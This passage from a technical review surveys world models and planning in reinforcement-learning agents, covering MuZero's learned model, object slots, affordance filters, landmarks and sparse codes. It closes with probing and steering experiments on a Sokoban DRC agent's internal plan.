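MuZero is the best-known system built this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three networks. The first turns the observation into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. The third outputs a policy and a value from a hidden state. Training runs the model forward five steps along actions the agent took and corrects its predictions of reward, value and policy.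 Nothing in the training requires the hidden state to match the true state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

MuZero chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time and mostly explores the promising branches. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, which AlphaZero has. In Go, its learned model worked as well as perfect rules even in searches of 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than those in training. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. The policy network alone also played Atari well, which suggests that training had already moved much of the benefit of search into the network, an effect called amortised planning.

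*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of how far the model is from value equivalence. But the result covers only the policy that collected the training data, and search is useful because it considers actions that this policy would not take.

#### Actions that the policy avoids

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) directly tested the model's predictions for those actions. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. For an agent's own policy, the model predicted the total reward of the next few steps almost perfectly, but the errors grew with the horizon, so MuZero's model isn't fully value equivalent even for that policy. They then enumerated every possible sequence of eight actions in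 Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. Such errors limit how much an agent can improve by planning. If the model undervalues a good policy, a deeper search in that model won't find that policy.

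In normal use, the policy network steers MuZero's search. When the search decides which action $a$ to try in a hidden state $z$, it picks the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value so far, $N$ counts previous tries and $\pi$ is the policy network's probability. An untried action with a probability of 1% gets one fiftieth of the bonus of an untried action with 50%. He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving all actions equal probability, and replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, search then failed completely. In Cart Pole it worked to some degree, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. With the policy network's guidance restored, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though only modestly,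 and not at all in Breakout.

The policy network thus saves time and also keeps the search in regions where the model is accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model's main contribution may be to give the agent a richer representation of values and policies. But their search experiment tested the model under difficult conditions. Random rollouts consist largely of actions that a trained policy would avoid, and they ran for up to 128 steps in models trained on rollouts of 5 or 10. MuZero's full search, which uses its value network, did substantially better than its policy network throughout training.

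The result is a bigger problem for inferring affordances from a model's predictions. That requires correct predictions for actions the policy avoids, which MuZero's model gets wrong most often.

#### Decoded rollouts and larger searches

MuZero's hidden states normally can't be displayed as pictures. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions with an added decoder that redraws the observation from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, the decoded boards stayed accurate over short rollouts and became blurry by 20 steps. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, errors appeared sooner, especially in small or moving objects. The decoder couldn't show Breakout's ball even without a rollout, although the agent averaged about 359 points. The hidden state may still encode the ball, because an error of a few pixels adds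 very little to the decoder's training loss. Training with the decoder also changes the hidden states, so the original MuZero's could be even less picture-like.

In some positions in MuZero's search trees for Gomoku, the model is wrong about the board but right about the winner, which is an example of value equivalence. The search has no built-in check for the end of the game, so it explores positions after one side has won, and others in which a stone is placed on an occupied square. The decoded boards for such positions are blurred. In one tree, White completes a row of five after Black has already won, and the predicted value still favours Black. On average, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game.

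Guei and colleagues argue that search also corrects the model's errors, because it averages the values of many positions. In Go, the average value over 15 or 30 steps of a rollout was much more accurate than single values, presumably because some were too high and others too low. Averaging removes errors only if they cancel out, which they don't if the model consistently misjudges a kind of action. In Pong, averaging made no difference, and the errors seemed to be mostly in the same direction. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman the scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

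## Experiments that build in objects, affordances and salient states

LeWorldModel and MuZero learned to represent scenes in whatever form lowered their training error. Some researchers instead build in part of the structure. They give each object its own vector, restrict a search to actions that can work, or specify which states a plan should pass through, and then measure whether predictions or plans improve.

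### A slot for each object

A slot-based model describes each frame with a small, fixed number of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. In the doorway puzzle, the player, the box and the walls might each have a slot. A push would then change the slots for the player and the box but not the one for the walls.

The usual way to fill the slots is slot attention, which starts from a picture cut into patches, each with a feature vector. Each patch has a fixed amount of attention, which is divided among the slots, and most of it goes to the slot that matches the patch best. Each slot then moves towards the average of the patches it attracted. After a few repetitions, patches that belong to the same object usually end up in the same slot. In a video, the slots from one frame are the starting point for the next, so a slot can follow an object as it moves. The objects aren't labelled, so a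 slot isn't guaranteed to hold exactly one object.

In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found that slots alone made planning much worse on the block-pushing task Push-T. All their models were built on DINOv2 features. DINO-WM predicts the features of 196 patches per frame. The slot models predict four object slots and also receive one vector for the action and one for the agent's own state.

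| Model | Vectors × length | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 × 384 | 91.33% |
| DINO-WM with a variant of DINOv2 | 196 × 384 | 88.00% |
| Slots with DINO-WM's predictor | 6 × 128 | 60.67% |
| Slots with a JEPA predictor | 6 × 128 | 76.00% |
| Causal-JEPA (slots hidden in training) | 6 × 128 | 88.67% |

A predictor that works on slots can do fairly well by extending each object's past motion and ignoring the other objects. Causal-JEPA removes this shortcut by hiding some objects during training. Suppose a white ball and a red ball collide. If the white ball's slot is hidden in every past frame except the earliest, the predictor has to infer the white ball's position from the red ball's sudden change of direction. The earliest frame stays visible to identify the hidden object, because the slots have no fixed order. Training minimises the squared error on the hidden past slots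 and on all future slots. When the trained model is used for planning, no past slots are hidden.

The new predictor therefore accounts for 15.33 points of the rise from 60.67% to 88.67%, and hiding objects accounts for the other 12.67. Causal-JEPA did not plan more successfully than DINO-WM, which has no slots. The success rates are consistent with three runs of 50 trials each. If so, the two models differ by four trials in 150, too few to rank them. Causal-JEPA was faster, planning 50 trials in 673 seconds where DINO-WM took 5,763, and its input has about 1% as many numbers.

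Hiding objects helped more clearly with questions about videos. CLEVRER is a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects, with questions such as what would have happened if one object had been absent. Each model predicted how a video would continue, and a separate network answered the questions from the slots. Hiding four of the seven slots during training raised accuracy on these counterfactual questions from 47.68% to 68.81%. With a different slot encoder, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.10% to 60.19%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.06%. The best competing slot model with that encoder reached 56.06%. Models without slots couldn't be tested because the question-answering network needs slots as input, so the results don't show whether slots are necessary.

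Despite the name Causal-JEPA, Nam and colleagues state that they don't claim to recover the true causes of motion. Hiding a ball changes the predictor's information without changing the scene, unlike moving the ball. Kim makes a related distinction between object-centric models, which divide the state into parts, and causal models, which capture how interventions change it. A predictor trained only on videos can learn that two events tend to occur together without learning what would happen if someone prevented one of them. *Do-JEPA* (2026) starts from the premise that interventions can identify causal variables that observation alone leaves ambiguous, and compares its method with Causal-JEPA on the same slots.

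### Models that lose small objects

An encoder can also fail to record the objects at all. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, built a task called SLIM, in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. The easiest levels require only moving the disc itself to the zone. In their tests LeWorldModel, again without slots, solved 98% of Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 SLIM trials. A hand-written controller that could read the simulator's state solved 82%, so most levels were feasible.

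Probes traced the failure to the encoder. The best estimate of the disc's position was off by 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing the average position. The predicted latents were also nearly identical whichever action the planner tried, so it had no basis for choosing an action.

Doubling the objects' radius produced no successes in 400 trials. Success depended instead on how much of the image changed in response to the agent's actions. Random actions change 0.64% of the frame per step in Push-T, where the large block moves whenever the dot touches it, but only 0.37% in SLIM. Strohm and colleagues then made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster. LeWorldModel succeeded in 10% of trials when 1.10% of the frame changed per step, and in 53% when 1.65% changed.

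If the disc and the objects rarely change the picture, an encoder can omit them with very little increase in prediction error. LeWorldModel's Gaussian term doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine what information the latents contain. The same thing may have happened in Zhu and colleagues' two-ball scene, where distances between latents didn't reflect the position of the ball the agent controlled.

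Strohm and colleagues repaired the model with a small extra network $h$, which has to work out the agent's action from two successive latents. During training they added its error,

$$|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t|^2,$$

and a similar term for predicted latents. The encoder now had to keep whatever revealed the action. The error in the disc's position fell to 8.5 pixels, the objects' positions became readable too, and success rose to 34.8%. When they trained the extra network on actions shuffled between examples, success stayed at 0.2%, so the information about actions made the difference, not the additional network.

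Most of the improvement was in moving the disc. The repaired model solved 99% of the levels that required no pushing, 24% of the medium pushing levels, 16% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. The 24% is weak evidence of purposeful pushing, because a policy that always moved in one well-chosen direction solved 20% of the medium levels. Across 28 trained models, every model whose predictions hardly varied with the action failed to plan, but success among the others ranged from 1% to 83%.

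*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent state of a large pretrained video model into four groups, according to whether the agent can control the content and whether the reward depends on it. Only the controllable groups receive the action, and the reward predictor takes only the reward-relevant groups as input. On a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for an expert, planning scores rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on variants with a changed background, object or maze. In new environments, neither model was meaningfully better than random.

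These gains are small and uneven. In one familiar maze, CausalDreamer scored 0.569, while a control model with the same extra training but no division scored 0.721. The division is also less strict than its labels imply, because every group is computed from the whole frame and a "controllable" group can still contain background.

### Affordances as a filter on search

Even a model that represents every object leaves the planner with many actions to consider, most of them pointless. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, use a formal definition of affordances to rule such actions out. It applies to abstract actions such as "pick up the orange block", which consist of many small movements. The intent of an abstract action $o$ in state $s$ is a probability distribution $P_I(\tau \mid s,o)$ over the trajectories $\tau$ that the action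 is supposed to produce. Let $P_{\text{true}}(\tau \mid s,o)$ be the distribution it really produces, $d$ a measure of distance between distributions and $\zeta$ a tolerance. The pair $(s,o)$ can belong to the set of affordances only if

$$d\bigl(P_I(\tau \mid s,o),\ P_{\text{true}}(\tau \mid s,o)\bigr) \le \zeta.$$

Suppose the intent is for the block to end up in the gripper every time, and only this outcome counts. If the robot's hand is next to the block and the grasp works 90% of the time, the two distributions differ by 0.1, so picking up the block is an affordance for $\zeta = 0.2$. If the hand is across the room, it misses the block and the difference is 1, so the same action is not an affordance.

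In the doorway puzzle, "push the box up" counts as an affordance at the start because the box moves up as intended. It counts even though it makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a planner still has to look ahead.

Some affordances hold across many tasks. For example, a robot can pick up a block with nothing on top of it whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. Khetarpal and colleagues call a set of affordances robust if the chance that one of them fails in a randomly drawn task is at most $\delta$.

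A partial model predicts outcomes only for the state-action pairs in the affordance set. With 10 possible actions, a search four steps deep must consider $10^4 = 10{,}000$ sequences. If the affordance set allows only 3 actions at each step, $3^4 = 81$ sequences remain.

If the filter removes a necessary action, the search can never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore also analyse a search that picks a filtered-out action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose the search draws sequences at random from the same 10 actions, and the task has exactly one solution. If the solution uses only afforded actions, the search takes about 123 tries on average with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 81 with $\varepsilon = 0$. If the filter wrongly removed one action in the solution, the search takes about 2,600 tries with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 10,000 without a filter.

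The best $\varepsilon$ depends on the task. Khetarpal and colleagues prove that a search that adapts to each task needs at most $e(2L+3)$ times as many tries as a search using the best $\varepsilon$, where $L$ is the length of the sequence. For four steps this factor is about 30, which could cancel much of the 123-fold saving. For ten steps it is about 63, but the possible saving is about 170,000-fold.

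They also extend the theorem from *General agents contain world models* to show that an agent competent at long tasks made up of afforded actions must encode the transition probabilities of those actions. The result gives no guarantee for other actions, which fits the finding that MuZero's predictions were worst for actions its policy avoided.

#### Language models as filter and simulator

Khetarpal and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to move blocks close to each other. A language model received a text description of the table and predicted the result of each action. In the partial version, it first listed the afforded actions, following instructions such as that a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it. The search ran at most four simulations, each up to ten steps deep. These are the averages for three blocks over four random seeds:

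| World model | Search score | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0 | 40 | Never finished |
| Partial, affordances from the language model | 3.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Partial, correct affordances from a program | 5.0 | 15.75 | 2 |

The filter led the search to rewarding states, but it didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, because listing affordances also takes calls. The search needed fewer calls only with the correct affordances. Four simulations are also very few, and the full model might have succeeded with more. With seven blocks, the partial model's reward during execution was 0.21, compared with −0.84 for the full model, but it varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.62).

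Wrong affordances can make a search fail even if the world model is perfect. In a three-block stacking task, Khetarpal and colleagues let the planner use the real simulator and varied only the accuracy of the affordances. Performance improved with accuracy, and badly wrong affordances made the search fail completely, especially when it could try only a few sequences. The simulator can't correct these errors because the search never simulates the actions that the affordances wrongly exclude.

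### Actions that unlock other actions

In survival games such as Crafter, an agent can mine stone only after it has made a wooden pickaxe. A simulator trained mostly on successful mining may predict that an agent without a pickaxe will get stone, and every later step of the rollout then starts from a false state. To prevent this, *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit graph of prerequisites to a simulator based on DreamerV3. Each node stands for an item, a tool or an ability, and arrows lead from prerequisites to what they unlock.

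The state of the graph is a list of zeros and ones that records what the agent has achieved, what has just become available and which prerequisites are satisfied. In the chain wood → pickaxe → stone, an agent that has gathered wood has achieved "wood", "pickaxe" is available, and "stone" is neither. AGWM predicts how this list changes after each action and uses it to predict the next state and image. The table gives the average squared error over rollouts of eight steps, in thousandths:

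| Game | Same simulator without a graph | AGWM |
|---|---|---|
| KeyDungeon | 10.64 | 5.63 |
| Relay | 621.3 | 6.11 |
| Cascade | 205.6 | 16.78 |
| Crafter | 5.07 | 5.56 |
| Craftax | 0.0041 | 0.0894 |

Zhang and colleagues designed two grid games, Relay and Cascade, so that each unlocking visibly recolours two squares. In these games, AGWM's error was 12 to 102 times lower than the ordinary simulator's. Its error was slightly higher in Crafter, where unlocking may change only a small icon, and about 22 times higher in Craftax, which gives the agent symbols instead of pictures. AGWM still detected 98.6% of the unlocking events in Craftax, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary simulator, but AGWM had a detector trained for this purpose, while the ordinary simulator had only a linear probe on its finished activations.

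A further test raises doubts about the explanation. In KeyDungeon, where a key opens a door, the error was 9.19 without a graph, 5.76 with a graph frozen in its starting state, and 5.23 with AGWM's own updated graph. Most of the improvement therefore came without tracking what the agent had unlocked. In another experiment on the same game, AGWM had a lower error than the ordinary simulator with a quarter of the training data, but not with all of it.

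Zhang and colleagues designed the graph for each game by hand, and training requires the game's true list of available actions. They also assume that abilities, once gained, are never lost. This holds for the abilities a pickaxe gives but not for Sokoban, where a push can make other pushes permanently impossible. They report prediction errors and detection rates, but not whether an agent plans better with AGWM.

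Affordances can also change when an agent moves to a new world, as in MARS, a set of Crafter variants in which, for example, cows attack or stone yields diamonds. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write rules about functional roles instead of named objects. In a new world, the rules stay fixed while the agent revises its assumptions about which object fills which role. The agent raises or lowers the probability of each assumption depending on whether it predicted the observed outcome, and can choose an action just to test one. Xiao and colleagues report that the method transfers well to worlds in which familiar objects behave differently.

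### Bottlenecks and landmarks

An affordance concerns one action, but a long plan may depend on a state that the agent has to reach many moves before the goal. Two small rooms with a door (`+`) between them show how a program can find such a state:

```
#########
#...#...#
#...+...#
#...#...#
#########
```

There are 18 squares besides the door, which make 153 pairs. In 81 of these pairs (53%), the squares are in different rooms, and every route between them goes through the door. The squares directly to the left and right of the door are each unavoidable for 80 pairs, and no corner is unavoidable for any pair. A program can identify the bottleneck by counting such pairs, without any information about what a door is.

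A planner that knows the bottleneck has fewer move sequences to search. The shortest route from the top left corner to the bottom right corner takes eight moves. With four possible moves at each step, there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ sequences of that length. If the planner first searches for the four moves to the door and then for the four moves from the door to the goal, it has to consider only $2 \times 4^4 = 512$.

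A planner can't check every pair of states in a large world or one with continuous positions. It can instead use learned landmarks, which are representative states chosen from experience. In *World Model as a Graph* (2021), Lunjun Zhang, Ge Yang and Bradly Stadie trained a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, then clustered the latents and used the cluster centres as landmarks. The planner searches a graph of landmarks, and a policy handles the short stretches between them.

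Measuring distance in steps is important because a planner that compares positions or pictures would overestimate how close it was to a goal behind a wall. The top squares on either side of the dividing wall, for example, are two columns apart but four moves apart. Landmarks don't have to be bottlenecks. Clustering might put one in the middle of each room and none at the door, but the estimated number of steps between them would still include the detour.

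Intermediate goals greatly improved planning with Strohm and colleagues' repaired model. Its planner normally receives only a picture of the finished level. When the researchers gave it pictures of three stages in turn (disc behind the object, object halfway to the zone, object in the zone), success rose from 27% to 62% on the medium pushing levels and from 16% to 55% on the hard ones. The world model was the same, so the improvement came from shorter searches and shorter rollouts.

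Only "disc behind the object" resembles a real bottleneck, since an object can reach the zone without passing exactly through the halfway point. This mattered in a version of the experiment where the stages were sentences. Moving to the next stage every seven steps succeeded in 34% of trials, while waiting for the simulator to confirm each stage succeeded in 21.5%, because most pushes never registered as halfway. The researchers chose the stages themselves, so the experiment shows that good intermediate goals help, but not that the model could have found them.

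### Choosing what to leave out

People seem to simplify a task before they plan. Mark Ho and colleagues, in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), proposed that a person chooses a simplified representation $c$ by weighing how good the resulting plan is against the effort of keeping more things in mind:

$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c).$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan under the simplified representation, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real task, and $C(c)$ is a penalty that grows with the number of objects in the representation.

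Suppose someone has to walk through a doorway to a target in the next room. A table stands beside the route, and a plant stands in a corner. Each step and each represented object subtracts 1 from the score. If the person represents only the dividing wall, the walk takes 12 steps and the score is $-12-1=-13$. Adding the table lowers the score to $-14$, and adding the plant lowers it to $-15$, because the route doesn't change. Leaving out the wall would be much worse, because the plan would lead straight into it. If the table instead blocks the route, the walk takes 16 steps when the person hasn't planned for the table and 13 when they have. Representing the wall alone then scores $-17$, while representing the wall and the table scores $-15$, so the table is worth representing.

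In Ho and colleagues' experiments, participants planned routes through mazes with several obstacles and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would represent. The idea is similar to value equivalence, in which a model only has to be right about what affects value, but here the simplification depends on the current task. Computing $V(c)$ for every possible simplification would take more effort than planning with the full map, so the formula describes which simplifications are good but doesn't explain how people find them.

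### Sparse codes that mark changes in the dynamics

Salient states often lie where the dynamics change, for example where a robot's hand first touches a block. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) modified LeWorldModel so that its latent marks such changes. They replaced the Gaussian target with one that produces a sparse code, in which many of the latent's numbers are exactly zero and the rest are positive. In their Push-T models, 28 to 63% of the numbers were still nonzero on average.

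An extreme case shows why zeros might make prediction easier. If a corridor is divided into 10 cells, 10 numbers can represent the agent's position, with a 1 for its cell and 0 elsewhere. "Move right" then only shifts the 1 to the next place, which a matrix can do exactly even if the physics within the corridor is complicated. Kuang and colleagues prove that, if a system's dynamics are smooth enough, a code of this kind can predict the next state as accurately as desired with one matrix per action. But the code can be very large, since six quantities with 10 intervals each require a million numbers.

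LpWM's codes are much more compact than those in the proof, so the proof only motivates the method. On Push-T, its sparse codes raised planning success by 11 to 57 percentage points over dense codes with a predictor of intermediate complexity. The two kinds of code did about equally well with a full transformer as the predictor, and both failed with the simplest linear predictor. In a simpler environment, the linear predictor succeeded almost every time with either kind. Sparse codes therefore helped only when the predictor was too weak to handle dense codes but strong enough for the task.

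Kuang and colleagues then examined which features were active in a world divided into zones, each with a different force acting on the agent. They measured the overlap between two sets of active features as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was high within a zone and dropped sharply at the borders, even when nothing in the picture marked the zones. A linear probe could identify the zone with 94 to 99% accuracy just from which features were active. The agent's position within the zone was easier to read from how strongly the features were active.

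With four zones and randomly placed goals, LpWM succeeded in 84.7% of trials, compared with 65.3% for LeWorldModel. With nine zones, LpWM succeeded in 58.7% and LeWorldModel in 50.0%. Both models were nearly perfect on goals taken from recorded episodes.

The result didn't carry over directly to a robot arm that picks up a cube. There, changes in which features were active correlated strongly with arm movement (0.87) and hardly at all with contact between the gripper and the cube (0.05). Kuang and colleagues added a training term that encouraged the same features to stay active from one frame to the next. The correlation with arm movement fell to 0.40, and the correlation with contact rose to 0.61. The code had become a better marker of contact, which the task depends on, but planning success didn't change.

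### Built-in structure and ordinary networks

If building in structure improves performance, the structure is useful for the task, but networks without it may not learn the same thing. DINO-WM matched Causal-JEPA on Push-T, but it could have done so with or without dividing the scene into objects internally. Failures of networks without built-in structure are more informative about ordinary training. On SLIM, an encoder that learned only to predict its own latents lost both the objects and the disc that the agent controlled.

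LpWM's invisible zones come closest to emergent structure because nobody labelled them, but the designers did force many features to be zero. To test whether an ordinary network learns to represent objects, affordances or subgoals by itself, researchers have to look inside one trained without such help. The most detailed work of this kind is on model-free agents that play Sokoban.

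## Reading and changing the plan of a Sokoban agent

The most closely studied Sokoban agents use a design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Guez, Mirza et al. introduced it at DeepMind in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) to test whether an agent can learn to plan without being given an explicit world model or search procedure. Their evidence came from the agent's behaviour, while Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. later trained their own DRC agents and looked for the plan in the activations.

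### How the DRC agent works

A DRC agent has a separate memory for every square of the board. In DRC(3,3), the version behind most of the results, each of three layers stores 32 numbers per square, called the cell state. To update one of these numbers, $c$, the layer computes a proposed new value $u$ and three gates $f$, $i$ and $o$, which lie between 0 and 1. It then sets

$$c' = f\,c + i\,u, \qquad h' = o\,\tanh(c').$$

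The gate $f$ controls how much of the old value $c$ is kept, $i$ controls how much of the new value $u$ is added, and $o$ controls how much the layer passes on as its output $h'$. If $c=2$, $f=0.9$, $u=-1$ and $i=0.5$, then $c' = 1.8 - 0.5 = 1.3$.

The gates and the new value for a square depend on the observation and on recent outputs at that square and its eight neighbours. The layer uses the same weights at every square, so what it learns to do near one box it also does near every other box. One pass through the three layers is a tick, and DRC(3,3) runs three ticks before each move. Information can therefore spread about one square per layer, or nine squares per move. Each layer also sends an average and a maximum over the whole board back to every square, which spreads information faster but in much less detail. A small final network turns the last layer's output into an action and an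 estimate of future reward.

Guez and colleagues measured planning by an agent's behavior rather than by its internal workings. They expected a planner to handle new layouts, learn from fairly little data and benefit from extra time. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A ResNet, a deep image network without memory, solved 96%, and an agent with an explicit world model solved 84% (its designers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions). DRC(3,3) had trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven. When it was trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick.

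Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent could use extra time by giving it thinking steps, time steps in which it computes on an unchanged observation before it acts. Up to ten thinking steps at the start raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percentage points, but did not help a network without the board-shaped memory.

The choice of levels probably contributed to the gain. The medium set consists of levels that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped at every step, so the set is skewed towards levels where carrying results from one step to the next is useful. The gain may also arise because the network starts each level with an empty memory and needs a few steps to fill it.

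### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network with a memory laid out like the board would also store its plan square by square. They defined two labels. One gives the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left, right or "never", which covers the rest of the episode. These are the box labels at the start of the doorway puzzle from the first section, with `>` for "right" and "never" on all other squares:

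```
#########
#...#...#
#.>>>>>T#
#...#...#
#########
```

The square to the left of the box has the agent label "from below", and the next five squares have the agent label "from the left". After the first push, the box label on the box's old square changes to "never".

The labels leave out timing. On a board with four boxes, they give each box's route but not which box moves first, and where routes cross, they record only the next visit to that square. Even a perfect reading of the labels would therefore not give the full sequence of actions.

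Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. A larger one reads a 3×3 block of squares. Averaging the F1 scores that they report for the five classes gives the following macro F1 scores:

| Label | Probe reads | Raw input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
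| Agent's entry | One square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's entry | 3×3 block | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box push | One square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box push | 3×3 block | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A one-square probe on the raw input is a weak baseline because it can't detect a wall on an adjacent square. The 3×3 comparison is fairer, and probes on the activations still score much higher. Using the larger block roughly doubles the scores on the raw input but adds at most about 8 points to those on the activations. So the network has already gathered information about walls, boxes and targets elsewhere on the board and stored the result at the square it concerns.

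### How the plan changes before the first move

When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets, often with a mistake such as a missing arrow. The box routes contain fewer mistakes than the agent's path, where mistakes tend to occur as the agent walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues infer that the network mainly works out the box routes and then adds the walking where necessary.

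They also read the arrows after every tick. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and the network replaces some of them. In one level, the agent in the first plan pushes a box down into a corridor towards a target. The box would block the corridor, so the agent could no longer get behind it to push it further or reach another box beyond. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target. Then they lead one box to a different target, leaving the first target for the box that can't reach any other.

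Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans. But they picked the examples from levels they designed for easy viewing, and a simple local rule could also make an arrow disappear.

A more systematic test used levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but permanently blocks the corridor. The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels of a given length, the agent needed no thinking steps for a corridor of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. Filling an empty memory should take the same time whatever the corridor's length, so it can't explain why longer corridors required more thinking steps.

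The arrows suggest that the agent uses the extra time to complete its plan. In the longest corridors, the planned path grows backwards from the far end during the thinking steps. Once the path reaches the entrance, the arrows at the first box change and the agent pushes that box aside. The entrance is a salient state, and the agent acts correctly only after its activations mark the entrance as part of its path.

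In 1,000 ordinary levels, the plan also became more accurate over the 15 ticks of five thinking steps. The network planned routes for boxes even in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan failed to include the shortcut in two of their five examples. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops revising them.

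### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows drive behaviour by editing them. They designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and mirroring the levels gave 200 of each type. Without edits to the arrows, the agent takes the short route.

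The edit has two parts. At every step, it adds the probe's weights for "never" to each square of the short way. It also adds the weights for one direction at the start of the long way, until the agent or the box has gone there. An edit counts as a success if the agent solves the level by the long way. For comparison, the researchers added random vectors of similar size:

| Edited layer | Agent path | Agent path, random | Box route | Box route, random |
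|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. On agent paths, their success varied between vectors with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent, whatever the disturbance encodes. The trained vectors did far better on agent paths and on box routes in the third layer, but the result for box routes in the first layer was much weaker. Leaving out the "never" part reduced success much more for agent paths than for box routes.

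The researchers also tested whether the edits could improve the agent's play. They made 200 corridor levels of the kind described above, none of which the agent could solve without thinking steps. One edit marked only that the agent would step onto the square at the corridor entrance, and another marked only that the box there would move aside. Each edit enabled the agent to solve levels it otherwise failed, as extra thinking steps do.

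The first version is the most informative of these experiments because the agent still pushed the box out of the way, even though the edit contained nothing about the box. The network must therefore have used one part of the plan to correct another. This is evidence for the fourth rung of the ladder from the first section, where predicted consequences decide whether the network keeps a plan. In layer 2, editing the agent's path was highly successful, while editing the box's route did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, editing the box's route worked much better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans in layer 2 or just after it.

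They also studied how the plan develops during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and fitted new probes to each copy. They counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy could solve only when given five thinking steps. Thinking steps reliably helped only once probes could read the arrows well, and the copies they helped were also the ones whose plans improved during those steps. This fits the idea that thinking steps help by improving the plan. However, many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

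### Single edits on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their DRC(3,3) for 2 billion steps, eight times as many as Bush and colleagues used. They released the network, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses its mechanism. Their probes read the outputs and cell states of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. They tested the probes on the hard set, which consists of levels that a partly trained DRC(3,3) had failed to solve in ten attempts. They left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

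The edits were much smaller than those in the handcrafted levels. At a given time step, Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or the agent currently stood, using the minimal edit from the section on probes. They then checked whether the agent's action changed to match:

| Edited label | Probe F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
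| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to push | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

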